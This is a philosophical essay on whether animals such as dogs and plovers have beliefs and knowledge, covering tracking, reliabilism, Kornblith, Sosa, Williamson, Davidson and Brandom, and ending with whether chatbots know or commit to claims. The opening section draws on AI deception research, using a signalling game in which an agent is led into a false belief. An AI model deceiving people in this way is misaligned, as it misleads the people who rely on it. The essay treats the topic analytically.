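Ward and colleagues proposed a definition of belief for AI agents in 2023 that refers only to behaviour. As Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, report it, an agent believes a proposition φ if

1. it acts as though it had observed that φ is true; and
2. it would have acted differently if it had observed that φ is false.

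Their example is a game between a signaller, who is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak, and a target, who cannot see which. The signaller chooses whether to defend or retreat, and the target then chooses whether to attack. The target gets 1 point for attacking a weak signaller or leaving a strong one alone. The signaller gets 2 points for not being attacked, plus 1 point for defending if strong or retreating if weak. In the solution that Sahbane and his co-authors consider, the target attacks only if the signaller retreats. A weak signaller therefore does better by defending, which earns 2 points, than by retreating and being attacked, which earns 1.

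When a weak signaller defends, the target holds back, as it would if it had observed strength. It would have attacked if it had observed weakness. So by this definition, the target falsely believes that the signaller is strong.

The second condition changes what the agent observes, which avoids the problem of the moved bone. Fido counts as believing that the bone is near the bush because he would have gone elsewhere if he had observed that it was gone. But a true belief of this kind need not be knowledge. When the signaller really is strong, the target's belief is true, but it fails Nozick's sensitivity condition because the target would have had the same belief if the signaller had been weak. Adding Nozick's conditions to this definition of belief would define knowledge entirely in terms of behaviour.

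This definition of belief is broad. Under it, the person who takes an umbrella because of a 30% chance of rain believes that it will rain, since they would have left the umbrella at home if they had observed that no rain was coming. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) calls this state "acceptance", which seems a better word. If an agent would do the same thing whether it observed that a claim was true or that it was false, like the full dog on the porch, its behaviour does not reveal whether it believes the claim.

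### What competent agents must contain

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, started from an agent's competence and asked what it implies about the agent. In their setting, an agent makes one decision based on some observations and gets a score. They assume that

- the decision affects the score but not the environment that the score depends on;
- the best decision depends on what the environment is like;
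- someone can change any variable in the environment, for certain or with some probability, and the agent is told about the change; and
- the agent does almost as well as possible after every such change, without further training.

They proved that in almost all such environments, the agent's choices determine an approximate causal model of the variables that affect the score, including those the agent does not observe. The approximation becomes exact as the agent's decisions approach the best possible.

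An agent's choices can reveal a probability. Suppose a bone is on the left with probability p, and we tell a perfectly competent agent that we will put it on the right with probability q and otherwise leave it alone. The agent should dig left as long as (1 − q)p is greater than 0.5. If it switches to the right at q = 0.375, then p = 0.5/0.625 = 0.8. Richens and Everitt's proof relies on finding switches like this one.

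Their more realistic example is a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have already had some treatment. To keep making good decisions without trial and error, the doctor must know how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a similar result for agents that act over many steps. They assume that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent can get from any state to any other and always sees the current one, and that the rules do not change. The agent does not act at random. Its goals are sequences of up to n sub-goals, or choices between such sequences, and it achieves each goal with at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability. Let P be the probability that a given action in a given state leads to some other state. The agent's policy then determines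 an estimate P̂ such that

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

In the proof, the agent chooses between the goal of getting the outcome at most k times in a series of attempts and the goal of getting it more than k times. P can be estimated from the value of k at which the agent's preference changes. If P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and n = 100, the estimate is off by at most about 0.07. But an agent can be perfect at goals that concern only the next step even if its policy contains no information about P.

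The researchers also tried the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The recovered models were still fairly accurate on average, and they improved as the agents mastered longer goals.

Richens and colleagues say that they cannot make "deeper epistemological claims" about what the agent knows. Their theorem shows that someone could recover a model from the agent's policy, not that the agent uses a model to plan. It also doesn't show that the policy tracks the environment. If the environment had been different enough, an agent with the same policy would have done badly, which resembles Flint's test, but tracking requires that the agent would then have had a different policy. Suppose a programmer filled in a policy at random and, by an enormous coincidence, got a perfect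 one. We could recover a model from it, but the policy would have been the same in any environment. Trained agents normally meet the tracking requirement, because training in a different environment would have produced a different policy.

The 2025 theorem is also about how the world responds to actions, not where hidden things are, because its agent always sees the current state, including where the bone is. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) shows that agents that see only part of their environment need a memory that keeps certain histories apart to perform well on average. For example, seeing the bone buried on the left and seeing it buried on the right lead to different predictions about digging, so an agent that does well enough on bets about those predictions cannot be in the same internal state after both. This is much closer to what the tracking argument needs, although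 it applies only to distinctions that the agent's tasks test. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the 2025 theorem to partly observed environments and to agents that choose partly at random, and shows that competence at far fewer goals is enough.

The assumption that an agent is competent at every goal is harder to defend. An agent that is 99% as good as possible at some step is less than 90% as good at a goal that requires the step eleven times in a row. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that for any imperfect agent without memory or randomness, the failure rate has no limit below 100% as goals get longer. They therefore test an agent's model one transition at a time. Their bound on the error for a transition that passes is about 0.04, using the same numbers as before. On this approach,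 an agent may have an accurate model of opening a gate and a poor one of crossing a river, which is also a more natural way to describe what an animal knows.

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) use the 2024 theorem but separate what an agent is in a position to know from what it believes. They call a variable knowable if the agent's observations always give one of its values probability 1, which is close to Dretske's condition for information. A football referee whose linesmen never make mistakes is in a position to know whether a player is offside. If he wrongly thinks the linesmen have taken bribes, he will ignore them and may make the wrong call.

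Friedl and his co-authors also point out that the 2024 theorem takes the agent's goal as given. Two goals can lead to the same behaviour throughout training but different behaviour afterwards. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) derive limits on how well an observer could predict an agent in a new environment from its past behaviour, even assuming that a world model guides it. Garrabrant's definition does not mention goals, but anyone applying it to a real animal has to infer what the animal could have done from what it does. A dog that always digs on the empty side of the yard has a false belief if it wants the bone, but may know exactly where the bone is if it wants to keep another dog away from it.

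## Other grounds for crediting animals with knowledge

The tracking view and Garrabrant's definition both depend on what a dog would or could do in situations that never arise. Other philosophers credit animals with knowledge because of how their beliefs form, or because they take knowing to be a basic state of mind that some animals share with us.

### Goldman's reliabilism

Alvin Goldman originally proposed that knowledge requires a causal link between the fact and the belief. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with one of Gettier's cases. Smith has good evidence that Jones owns a Ford, and infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. Jones has no Ford, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona. Smith does not know that his conclusion is true, because Brown's whereabouts played no part in causing him to believe it. Dretske's lava case shows that a causal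 link is not enough for knowledge.

In "What Is Justified Belief?" (1979), Goldman argued that a belief is justified, roughly, if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Seeing and remembering normally qualify, while guesswork and wishful thinking do not. Reasoning needs a slightly different standard, because even perfect reasoning from false premises often leads to false conclusions. Goldman therefore required only that it mostly yield true beliefs when it starts from true ones. Fido's memory of where someone buried his bone can meet the first standard.

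The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* treats tracking as another way of requiring reliability. But sensitivity concerns whether the subject would still hold a particular belief if it were false, whereas Goldman's standard concerns how often a belief-forming process gets things right. Goldman's standard is therefore more lenient towards a dog that is right nine times in ten. It is hard to say, however, which situations count towards the success rate. Robert Brandom bases a criticism of reliabilism on this difficulty, using the case of a driver who sees the one real barn among many fakes.

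### Kornblith's plovers

Goldman developed his account largely by considering what we would say about imaginary cases. In *Knowledge and Its Place in Nature*, Kornblith (2002) wants to study knowledge itself rather than our concept of it, much as chemists study aluminium itself. He draws on cognitive ethology, which explains animals' behaviour in their natural surroundings partly by what they believe and want.

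One of his examples is the piping plover, a small shorebird that nests on open ground. When a predator approaches, a plover may move away from the nest dragging a wing as if it were broken, and the predator follows what looks like an easy meal. Carolyn Ristau's field experiments suggest that plovers watch whether an intruder is following, and that they learn to tell people who have threatened the nest from people who have walked past it.

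Cockram (2014), in *Challenging Exclusionary Naturalism*, and a Harvard course handout, *A Naturalistic Account of Intuitions* (2007), both reconstruct Kornblith's argument. Applied to the plover, it goes roughly like this:

1. To lead a fox away, a plover must take in where the fox is, remember where the nest is, and combine the two.
2. What it does with this information depends on what it wants, so the states that carry the information are beliefs.
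3. Belief is enough to explain a single display. The plover drags its wing because it believes a fox is near, even if the "fox" is a log.
4. It takes more to explain why plovers as a species have this ability and have survived with its help. Their beliefs must usually be true, and not by accident, so plovers must have a stable capacity for forming true beliefs in the places where they live.
5. The explanation therefore needs reliably produced true belief.
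6. Reliably produced true belief is a natural kind, and it is what we have been talking about all along when we talk about knowledge.

Kornblith follows the philosopher Richard Boyd in taking a natural kind to be a cluster of properties that keep occurring together because they support one another. The handout expresses doubt that being a belief, being true and being reliably produced support one another. Kornblith could answer that they do over generations. A reliable capacity gives plovers true beliefs, true beliefs help them raise chicks, and the chicks inherit the capacity.

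Step 4 is less secure. A plover that took every log for a fox would waste some time but lose few eggs, so natural selection could favour a capacity that is often wrong, as long as its mistakes do little harm.

### Would information be enough?

The strongest objection is that although plovers need accurate information, this does not mean they have beliefs, let alone knowledge. Kornblith writes that anyone who thinks animals' minds pick up and process information must accept that animals have knowledge. Bermúdez (2006), in *Knowledge, Naturalism, and Cognitive Ethology*, thinks this may be a basic mistake. Parts of an animal process information, and the sciences that explain behaviour in these terms rarely need the concepts of belief or knowledge. Ethologists like Ristau, by contrast, attribute beliefs and desires to the whole animal.

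Bermúdez's position comes close to implying that information without belief would explain the plovers' survival equally well, though he does not claim this. Suppose a mechanism in the plover's brain registers the fox's direction and steers the bird away from the nest. If the mechanism is accurate enough, the species survives whether or not any plover believes anything.

Kornblith (2006), in *Reply to Bermudez and BonJour*, answers that attributing belief and knowledge to animals explains patterns in their behaviour that nothing else available explains. Neuroscience could in principle overturn these explanations, but he sees no more reason to expect this than to expect physics to overturn biology. This is a reasonable answer to the appeal to a simple steering mechanism, which would not lead us to expect a plover to treat two people differently because of what each did last week. But a more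 elaborate mechanism might, and Kornblith doesn't address that possibility separately.

The handout points out that even if the explanation does need reliably produced true belief, it may not require calling this knowledge. Goldman makes a similar point in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, in his review of Kornblith's collected papers, *A Naturalistic Epistemology*. True beliefs, justified beliefs and reliably produced true beliefs all exist, and scientists could study any of them. Watching plovers will not tell us which of these is knowledge, so Goldman thinks we still have to ask which cases people would call knowing. Kornblith thinks "knowledge" works like "gold" and refers to whatever its clear examples turn out to have in common. But Bermúdez notes that internalists and externalists disagree about which examples are clear.

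Bermúdez's main objection is that people and animals may not share a single kind of knowledge. He argues that nobody can think "A or B" without being able to think about how the truth of one thought bears on the truth of another, and that this requires language. If so, even our unreflective beliefs are connected in ways that a plover's cannot be. Kornblith replies that young children use "or", and draw the right conclusions from it, long before they have any idea of a truth value. He also cites medieval philosophers' example of a dog that chases an animal to a fork in the path, sniffs one branch, finds no scent and runs down the other without sniffing.

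Neither example settles the matter. The children already have a language, so their case shows at most that Bermúdez requires too sophisticated a concept. The dog example comes from a medieval claim, not an experiment, and a dog might simply have learned to try the other path when the first has no scent.

### Sosa's two grades of knowledge

Ernest Sosa grants that animals know things but thinks people can know them in a better way. He counts a belief as knowledge if it is apt, meaning accurate because of the believer's competence. He compares this to archery, where a hunter may hit a deer because she shoots well. She may also have chosen the shot well, having judged that the wind, light and distance gave her a good chance. Animal knowledge requires only the equivalent of shooting well. Reflective knowledge also requires the subject to believe, aptly, that the first belief is apt, and most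 people would not expect that of a dog.

Kornblith accepts that people can reflect on their beliefs but denies that this gives them another kind of knowledge. He compares reflection to an extra sense organ, which would give an animal a new way of knowing things without changing what knowing is. Reflection can also mislead. When researchers showed people several identical products, they tended to prefer the ones on the right, but explained their choice by saying that the product was better made. According to Kornblith, reflection made such people more confident of their mistakes. This is a problem for anyone who thinks that reflection as such improves our beliefs, but less of a problem for Sosa, who requires the belief about one's own competence to be true.

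Henderson and Horgan (2013), in *Risk sensitive animal knowledge*, agree with Sosa that a knower must be sensitive to the risk of error, but they do not think this requires beliefs about one's own beliefs. In one example, a biologist in an Appalachian forest is about to identify a bird as a pine grosbeak but holds back because the species would be very unusual there. The same biologist identifies a summer tanager without hesitation. Long training has built this caution into the biologist's perception, and Henderson and Horgan suggest that training can do the same for a dog or a monkey. They also think that a belief formed with no sensitivity to risk is not knowledge of any kind, so there is only one grade of knowledge, which many animals may have.

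This matters for the dog that smells its bone on 80% of days and guesses on the rest. Dretske's theory allows that the dog knows where the bone is whenever it smells the bone. Henderson and Horgan would presumably ask how the dog behaves when the wind keeps it from smelling the bone. If it hesitates or searches more widely, it is sensitive to the risk. If it digs as readily as on other days, they have a reason to deny that it knows even when it smells the bone. Opt-out tests, which let an animal decline a trial, look for this kind of caution.

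### Knowledge first

Timothy Williamson starts with knowledge, whereas all these accounts start with belief and add something. He holds that knowledge is the most general factive mental state, meaning one that nobody can be in unless the thing in question is true. 3:16 AM's *Why Jennifer Nagel's Knowledge Is Relevant For Educational Thinking* describes knowing as the common core of seeing that something is so, noticing it and remembering it. A dog that sees that its bone is near the bush would therefore know that the bone is there. But it remains to be shown that a dog can see *that* the bone is there, and doesn't just see the bone.

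Many philosophers object that knowledge can't be a mental state, because mental states depend only on what is going on inside the subject. Fido can lose his knowledge when a fox takes his bone, even though nothing inside him changes. In *Knowledge as a mental state*, Nagel (2011) thinks this intuition about mental states is an illusion. People also feel that a moving object is driven by an inner "impetus", although their own predictions of how it will fall take account of gravity, which is outside it. Similarly, we predict what other people will do partly from how they are related to their surroundings, such as what they can see.

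Nagel also relies on evidence that learning to attribute mere belief to others is harder than learning to attribute knowledge. Phillips, Buckwalter and colleagues collect much of this evidence in *Knowledge before Belief* (2021). In one experiment, chimpanzees competed with another chimpanzee for food. They were more likely to go for the better food if their competitor had not seen where it ended up. But they behaved the same way whether someone had moved the food to another container, which gave the competitor a false belief, or had taken it out and put it back in the same one.

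Rhesus monkeys show a similar pattern. When a person had watched an object go into one of two boxes, the monkeys looked longer if she reached into the wrong one, which suggests they were surprised. If the object had changed boxes while she was looking away, they looked equally long wherever she reached, as if they had no expectation.

From about six months, human infants understand that what someone has seen affects what they do. If a person reaches for one object rather than another, infants expect her to prefer it in future, unless she couldn't see the other object. At three, children can usually say whether someone knows what is in a closed container, but most can't say where someone with a false belief thinks an object is until they are four or older. Phillips and his co-authors acknowledge that the evidence on belief is mixed. Some studies suggest that great apes and infants understand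 false beliefs, but researchers disagree about how to interpret the results, and several attempts to replicate the infant findings have failed.

Commentators, including the psychologist Michael Tomasello, objected chiefly that apes and infants may recognise something simpler than knowledge of facts, such as whether someone has encountered an object. The reply was that animals may not think about abstract facts at all, in which case they could hardly attribute knowledge of them to anyone. Children, who do think about facts, still master "knows" before "thinks".

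In an experiment by Horschler, Santos and MacLean, monkeys watched as a person saw a piece of fruit go into a container and a screen then blocked her view. If the container briefly moved off the fruit and back, the monkeys still expected her to reach for the right place. If the fruit briefly left the container and returned, they did not. This is hard to explain if monkeys attribute true beliefs, since her belief was true both times. But it isn't obvious that she stopped knowing where the fruit was just because it had briefly moved. The monkeys may have tracked whether she had seen the fruit's latest movement, which would favour the commentators.

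### Knowing and recognising knowledge

Whether a monkey recognises that a person knows something is a different question from whether the monkey itself knows anything. In another experiment, chimpanzees and bonobos saw a human competitor watching someone hide food, but could not themselves see which container it went into. When the competitor then reached for a container, the apes tended to choose the same one. They apparently took the competitor to know where the food was, although they did not know themselves. Conversely, Fido might know where his bone is without being able to recognise that anyone else knows anything.

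The ability to recognise knowledge also doesn't show what knowledge is. Bricker argues in *True belief about knowledge* that this ability is probably a by-product of limits on what primate brains can process, and that it would have evolved whether or not there were any mind-independent facts about knowledge. Someone who rejects this argument still needs a further reason to conclude that knowledge really is as monkeys and infants treat it. The monkey experiments do provide some evidence about whether monkeys themselves know things, because a monkey that expects a person to reach into the correct box must itself have kept track of where the object went.

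### A berry and a lamp

The tracking view sometimes denies knowledge where these other views grant it. In a case adapted from one of Sosa's, a bird sees a red berry in good light and takes it to be red. If the shop had sold out of red berries, the researcher who put the berry there would have used a white one and lit it with a hidden red lamp. The shop had plenty, so she was never likely to need the lamp. But if the berry had not been red, it would have been a white one under red light, and the bird would still have taken it to be red.

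The bird therefore fails the sensitivity condition, whether we test its beliefs or its behaviour. Holding its method fixed does not change this, since it would have used its eyes in either case. Yet its colour vision is nearly always right where it lives, so Goldman and Kornblith can say it knows. Sosa can credit it with animal knowledge, because it is right thanks to its own competence. Williamson requires a belief to be safe, meaning that it could not easily have been false, and the bird's belief seems to meet that condition too. It is natural to side with them against the tracking view here.

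If the researcher had instead tossed a coin to decide between the red berry and the lamp, the bird's belief could easily have been false. Williamson would then have a reason to deny that the bird knows, but a reliabilist who judges colour vision by its record in the bird's normal surroundings would not.

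## The view that knowing requires language and reasons

Goldman, Kornblith, Sosa and Williamson can all say that the bird believes the berry is red. Donald Davidson would have denied it. He held that a creature without language has no beliefs, so if knowing something requires believing it, the bird knows nothing. Wilfrid Sellars and Robert Brandom reach a similar conclusion for a different reason. They hold that to know something is to take a position that others can ask one to defend, and no one can ask a bird to defend a position.

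### The dog at the wrong tree

Norman Malcolm described a dog chasing a neighbour's cat. The cat runs towards an oak, swerves at the last moment and goes up a maple. The dog misses the swerve, rears up against the oak and barks into its branches. Malcolm thought that anyone watching would say that the dog thinks the cat went up the oak, and would almost certainly be right.

In "Rational Animals" (1982), Davidson asked what exactly the dog thinks. The oak is also the oldest tree nearby. Does the dog believe that the cat is in the oak, in the oldest tree, or in the tree the cat climbed last time? In a person, these would be separate beliefs. A neighbour could believe that the cat is in the oak but wrongly believe that the maple is older, and we could find this out by talking to her. It is hard to see what would settle the question for the dog.

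We could say that the dog believes, of that tree, that the cat went up it, and leave open how the dog thinks of the tree. Davidson replied that the dog must still think of it in some way. To think of it as a tree, the dog would need many general beliefs about trees, such as that they grow, need soil and water, and burn. No single one of these beliefs is essential, but without many of them we have no reason to say that the dog's belief is about a tree. He had made the same point in "Thought and Talk" (1975) about ancient people who supposedly believed that the earth is flat. We identify the earth partly as one of several large, cool bodies that circle a hot star. If the ancients believed nothing like that, it is less clear that they had beliefs about the earth.

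Hans-Johann Glock, among others, replies that a coarse-grained belief is still a belief. If nothing the dog could do would show whether it thinks of the tree as "the oak" or as "the oldest tree", it has neither of those beliefs, but it may have a cruder one that doesn't distinguish them. Experiments could make our description of the belief more exact. We could take the dog away, fell the oak, and see whether the dog comes back to the same spot or looks for another tree.

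Bermúdez thinks that some kinds of reasoning require language, but he has proposed that an animal's belief is true when the action it guides would get the animal what it wants. Staying at the oak would get the dog its cat only if the cat were up there, and it isn't, so the dog's belief is false. We can say this without deciding whether the dog has the concept of an oak.

### Stich's dilemma

Stich (1979), in *Do Animals Have Beliefs?*, argued that the cases for and against animals having beliefs are equally good. The case for is that we explain what dogs do in the same way as what people do. A man who saw his wife put beer in the refrigerator goes there when he wants a beer, and a dog that saw where its bone went goes there when it wants the bone. If scientists found a theory that explained the dog's behaviour without beliefs and desires, it would be remarkable if they could not adapt it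 to the man.

We cannot say what a dog believes. Suppose Fido sees his master bury a meaty bone in the yard, and paws at the spot. Fido has no idea what bones do inside an animal. He would take no interest in the tiny bones of the middle ear, but would happily accept a plastic bone coated in flavoured soy protein, and nobody could explain the difference to him. If a person were this ignorant about bones and could not be taught, we would not say that they had beliefs about bones.

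The philosopher David Armstrong thought that animal psychologists might eventually discover exactly what dogs believe. Stich imagines that they succeed in listing every combination of shape, texture and chemistry that makes Fido treat something as a bone. Even then, he argues, it would be wrong to say that Fido believes there is a bone in front of him. It would be even worse to say that Fido believes there is an object with a particular geometry and chemical composition, since only someone who knew some chemistry could believe that. We state what someone believes by finding a sentence that plays a similar part among our own beliefs, and Fido's other beliefs are too unlike ours for any sentence to fit.

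Stich argues that a dog may have states that work like beliefs, arising from perception and combining with desires to produce action, although we have no sentence that expresses their content. He concludes that our ordinary concept of belief does not settle whether these states are beliefs. If every belief needed a content that we could state, he argues, a scientist of the distant future whose theory was utterly foreign to us would have no beliefs about it, which is absurd. His view is therefore milder than Starzak and Newen suggest in *How to ascribe beliefs to animals*, where they list him with Davidson among those who think that animals' lack of language shows they have no beliefs.

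This is a problem for anyone who says that Fido knows things, because knowledge has to be true. Stich sees no obvious way for a belief to be true or false if we cannot state its content. Bermúdez's proposal offers a way, at least for beliefs that lead directly to action. The behavioural version of tracking avoids the problem by letting us choose the proposition. We say that there is a bone near the bush, which is true, and ask whether Fido's state depends on the bone being there.

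### Surprise and the concept of belief

Davidson admitted that the problem of content shows only that there probably can't be much thought without language. His argument that there can't be any goes roughly as follows:

1. A creature that has beliefs must be capable of surprise.
2. To be surprised is, in part, to realise that something one believed was false.
3. Only a creature with the concept of belief, and so with a grasp of the difference between what it believes and what is the case, can realise this.
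4. Only a creature that communicates with others in a language can grasp that difference.
5. So only a creature with language has beliefs.

Davidson's example is a man who believes there is a coin in his pocket, empties the pocket and finds no coin. A loud noise could startle the man even if he believed nothing, but according to Davidson, to be surprised he has to notice a contrast between what he used to believe and what he believes now. Davidson claimed that nobody could have a whole stock of beliefs without sometimes discovering that one was wrong, not that people reflect on each belief as they form it.

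For the fourth step, Davidson offered an analogy he called triangulation. Someone bolted to the ground can tell the direction of an object but not its distance, while someone who can move can take a second bearing and work out where it is. Two people who react to the same cat and talk about it also have two lines that meet at the cat. Each can find that the other disagrees, and so can come to think of the cat as being somewhere regardless of what either of them believes. Davidson admitted that he did not know how to show that language is the only way to get the idea of objective truth, and he put the word "argument" in quotation marks. The fourth step is therefore a conjecture, and the conclusion depends on it.

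The second step is also doubtful. Suppose Fido digs near the bush, finds nothing, sniffs the hole and starts digging more widely. He seems to have expected a bone and to have changed his mind. For that he needs to represent the bone first as being there and later as missing, but he doesn't need to represent a belief. The man with the empty pocket may well be thinking about the coin rather than his beliefs.

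Davidson discussed a more elaborate case, invented by Donald Weiss. Arthur is a superdog from another planet who hatches on earth and grows up alone, without language, while people watch him through one-way mirrors. One day he heats a piece of unfamiliar metal and finds that he still can't hammer it into shape. He paces about, sits motionless for fifteen minutes, then leaps up, builds a much bigger fire and succeeds. Davidson agreed that if Arthur was surprised, he had beliefs and reflected on them. But he thought that Weiss's description assumed what it was supposed to prove. Perhaps it did, but then it is hard to imagine what an animal without language could do that would count as evidence that it had beliefs.

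Davidson accepted that a week-old infant has no beliefs. Three-year-olds are harder for him to explain, because they can tell people where their toys are, but most cannot yet work out what someone with a false belief thinks. If this means that they lack the concept of belief, then on his view they have no beliefs either. If a simpler grasp of being wrong is enough, such as looking again when a toy isn't where they expected, then dogs may have it too. Davidson wrote in one place that thought is a matter of degree, "as it surely is with a developing child", and in another that there is a dramatic difference between having some beliefs and having none. The first remark is easier to reconcile with what we know about children, but it also allows that dogs may think to some degree.

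Davidson had a better answer to the point that we successfully explain animals' behaviour by their beliefs. Someone who knew nothing about heat-seeking missiles might have no better explanation of a missile's movements than that it wanted to destroy an aeroplane and believed it could do so by turning left. This person could be justified in saying so and still be wrong, so explaining something by its beliefs can work even if it has none. We reject this explanation for the missile because we have a better one, based on what its designers believed and wanted. Davidson conceded that for many animals we often have no better explanation, and that they behave far more like us than missiles do.

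Dretske replies to views of this kind that Fido can know where his bone is without understanding what knowledge is. Davidson could agree that having a state does not usually require a concept of that state, but insist that belief is an exception because believing something involves understanding that it could be false. He could also accept that Fido's behaviour depends on the bone in just the way the tracking view requires. He allowed that animals can tell colours and shapes apart, learn, and generalise from what they have learned, all "without entertaining any propositions". But he would reject the premise that a state that guides behaviour suited to p is a state of taking p to be so.

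### The pottery expert and the chicken-sexers

Sellars wrote in *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956) that when we say someone knows something, we are placing their state in "the logical space of reasons", where people justify what they say, and not just describing that state. In his example, John sells neckties in a shop that has installed electric lighting. He takes a blue tie to be green until a customer carries it outside. He learns that colours can look different under the lamp, and starts to correct for it. Sellars concluded that seeing that a tie is green, rather than merely responding differently to green ties, requires knowing something about the conditions in which things look the colour they are. The bird under the red lamp cannot learn about those conditions through conversation.

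Sellars therefore required people who report what they see to know that their reports are reliable. In "Insights and Blindspots of Reliabilism" (1998), Brandom gives up this requirement for individual cases. He describes an expert on Central American pottery who has learned to tell Toltec fragments from Aztec ones by looking. She can't name any feature that distinguishes them, and distrusts her impressions, so she waits for microscopic and chemical tests before reporting anything. Her colleagues have noticed that she is nearly always right. They may reasonably say that she knew a fragment was Toltec before the tests came back, though she could not have defended the claim.

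Brandom's second example is the people who sort chicks by sex for the poultry industry. As he tells it, they do this very reliably without knowing how, and they think they are going by sight when they are going by smell. This may not be true of real chicken-sexers, but it could be true of someone. His third example builds on blindsight, a condition in which people with damage to the visual part of the brain say they see nothing in some region but can guess well above chance what is there. Since these patients are only guessing, they do not believe what they say. Brandom imagines an enhanced version in which the subjects are firmly convinced, for no reason they can give, and are reliably right. He is willing to call this knowledge.

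These concessions seem to leave little reason to exclude Fido, who is also reliably right and cannot say why. Brandom answers that when we credit somebody with knowledge, we attribute a claim to them, treat them as entitled to it, and endorse it ourselves. These steps roughly correspond to belief, justification and truth in the traditional analysis. A colleague who trusts the pottery expert reasons "she thinks it is Toltec, and she is usually right, so it is Toltec", but this reason is the colleague's. Fido's owner can reason in the same way from Fido's digging, and can also reason from a thermometer to the temperature, but neither inference shows that the dog or the thermometer has made a claim.

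According to Brandom, the expert's response counts as a belief about Toltec pottery because she knows what follows from it. If the fragment is Toltec, it is not Aztec, and people made it in a certain region and period. A parrot that has learned to squawk "that's red" at red things responds just as reliably, as does iron that rusts in damp air, but the parrot draws no conclusions from a thing's being red and treats nothing as evidence against it. Knowledge without reasons is therefore possible only as an exception. The expert can have it because she learned her concepts in a community that gives and asks for reasons, and she belongs to that community. If nobody in a community ever gave or asked for reasons, its members might still respond to things very accurately, but they would be measuring instruments, and their responses would not be beliefs.

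This argument is stronger than the demand that every knower defend every belief, and examples of inarticulate experts do not refute it. But it shows at most that an isolated response is not a belief, and Fido's responses are connected. He digs near the bush if he smells the bone there, but stops and gives chase if he then sees another dog carrying it off. *Brandom and the brutes* objects more broadly that Brandom has no good reason to reserve contentful thought for those who can offer and ask for reasons, and that his own theory does not naturally lead to this restriction.

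Brandom could answer that Fido only moves from one state to another, whereas a speaker who calls a fragment Toltec is obliged to withdraw the claim if the fragment turns out to be Aztec, and others can hold the speaker to this. It is less clear why knowing where a bone is should require such an obligation. Brandom also objects that how reliable someone is depends on which situations we count, but Zalabardo (2017), in *Inferentialism and knowledge*, argues that this does not undermine accounts of tracking that use conditional probabilities, such as Roush's.

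### When a machine gives the reasons

The pottery expert cannot say how she tells Toltec pottery from Aztec. A chatbot would list distinguishing features at once and answer objections to the list. If knowing requires the ability to give reasons in words, the chatbot has a stronger claim to knowledge than the expert, and Fido has no claim at all. Many people who think that dogs know nothing because they cannot talk would be unhappy to rank the chatbot above the expert.

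Davidson answered this in 1990, when he discussed Alan Turing's proposal to test whether a machine can think by conversing with it in writing. He saw no reason in principle why a machine could not think, but he argued that conversation alone can't show that it does, because the interrogator never sees how the machine's words are connected to things. He thought the machine must also have the right history. A computer that has never had anything to do with dogs, in his view, has no thoughts about dogs, whatever it prints.

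He also complained that a computer can give the departure time of the Tuesday flight from Turin to London without knowing what a flight is or that Tuesday is a day of the week. This was true of computers in 1990, but a current chatbot can explain what a flight is, what an airport is for and which day comes after Tuesday, so it at least appears to have the rich network of beliefs that Davidson required.

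Fido and the chatbot fail Davidson's conditions for different reasons. Fido has lived among bones and bushes all his life, but he has no language and few general beliefs. The chatbot has language and can produce a great many general beliefs, but a plain language model has dealt only with text. The chatbot is excluded because its states may not be connected to things in the right way, and a defender of tracking would also want to know whether they are.

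Davidson's requirement that a believer have the concept of belief might exclude the chatbot too. *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can’t Perform Speech Acts* (2026) argues that language models cannot learn causal relations and that understanding other minds means having a causal theory of them, so models lack this understanding and cannot perform speech acts such as asserting. The first premise is the more doubtful one, because Richens and Everitt's theorem implies that any agent that copes well enough with changes to its environment has learned a causal model of it, though a language model may not satisfy the theorem's conditions.

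Philosophers who apply Brandom's ideas to chatbots mostly argue that giving fluent reasons is not enough for knowledge, because a chatbot does not commit itself to anything. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) compares the feedback models get in training with the giving of reasons. When people mark an answer as bad, training adjusts the model's parameters, but the model has not considered an objection and accepted it. On this account, a model that outputs "Paris is the capital of France" has made no commitment it is prepared to defend. That does not quite describe how chatbots behave, since a chatbot will defend the claim at length if challenged, so the question is whether anything is at stake for it when it does.

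Fenoglio (2026) argues in *Asymmetric Communication* that to undertake a commitment is to hold a position in a practice where others can challenge and sanction you, and where you bear the consequences of losing their trust. In conversations between people and language models, only the people decide what is correct and are accountable. Fenoglio holds that better performance cannot change this, because no behaviour can show that a system occupies such a position. He leaves open whether future institutions could give one to an artificial system.

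This answer excludes chatbots, but it has an odd consequence if knowing depends on such a position, as Brandom holds. Suppose two firms use copies of the same model, and only the first checks its copy's reports, withdraws the copy's permissions when the reports are false and restores them when the reports improve. If these arrangements ever amounted to holding the copy responsible, it might know where a file is while the other copy did not, even though both would find the file in the same way and give the same reasons for their answer.

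Some researchers look for signs of commitment in what models do. Muhammad (2026), in *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, examined one short answer by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet on whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends. He first pressed the model to use more morally loaded words, then told it to suppose that a study had contradicted one of its optimistic assumptions. The model stayed coherent and could talk about revising its view, but it did not clearly take back the claims that depended on the assumption. Muhammad cautiously concludes that people use explanations like the model's as tools for reasoning with each other, and that the model is not yet clearly a participant in that reasoning. One answer from one model is very little evidence, and people are not always good at withdrawing claims either.

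*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) proposes to measure something similar. Anyone who asserts that Paris is the capital of France is committed to France being a sovereign country and Paris being a city. A model that makes the assertion but denies either of these contradicts its own commitments. Passing such a test would not satisfy Fenoglio, but it would be evidence of the inferential connections that, for Brandom, distinguish the pottery expert from the parrot.

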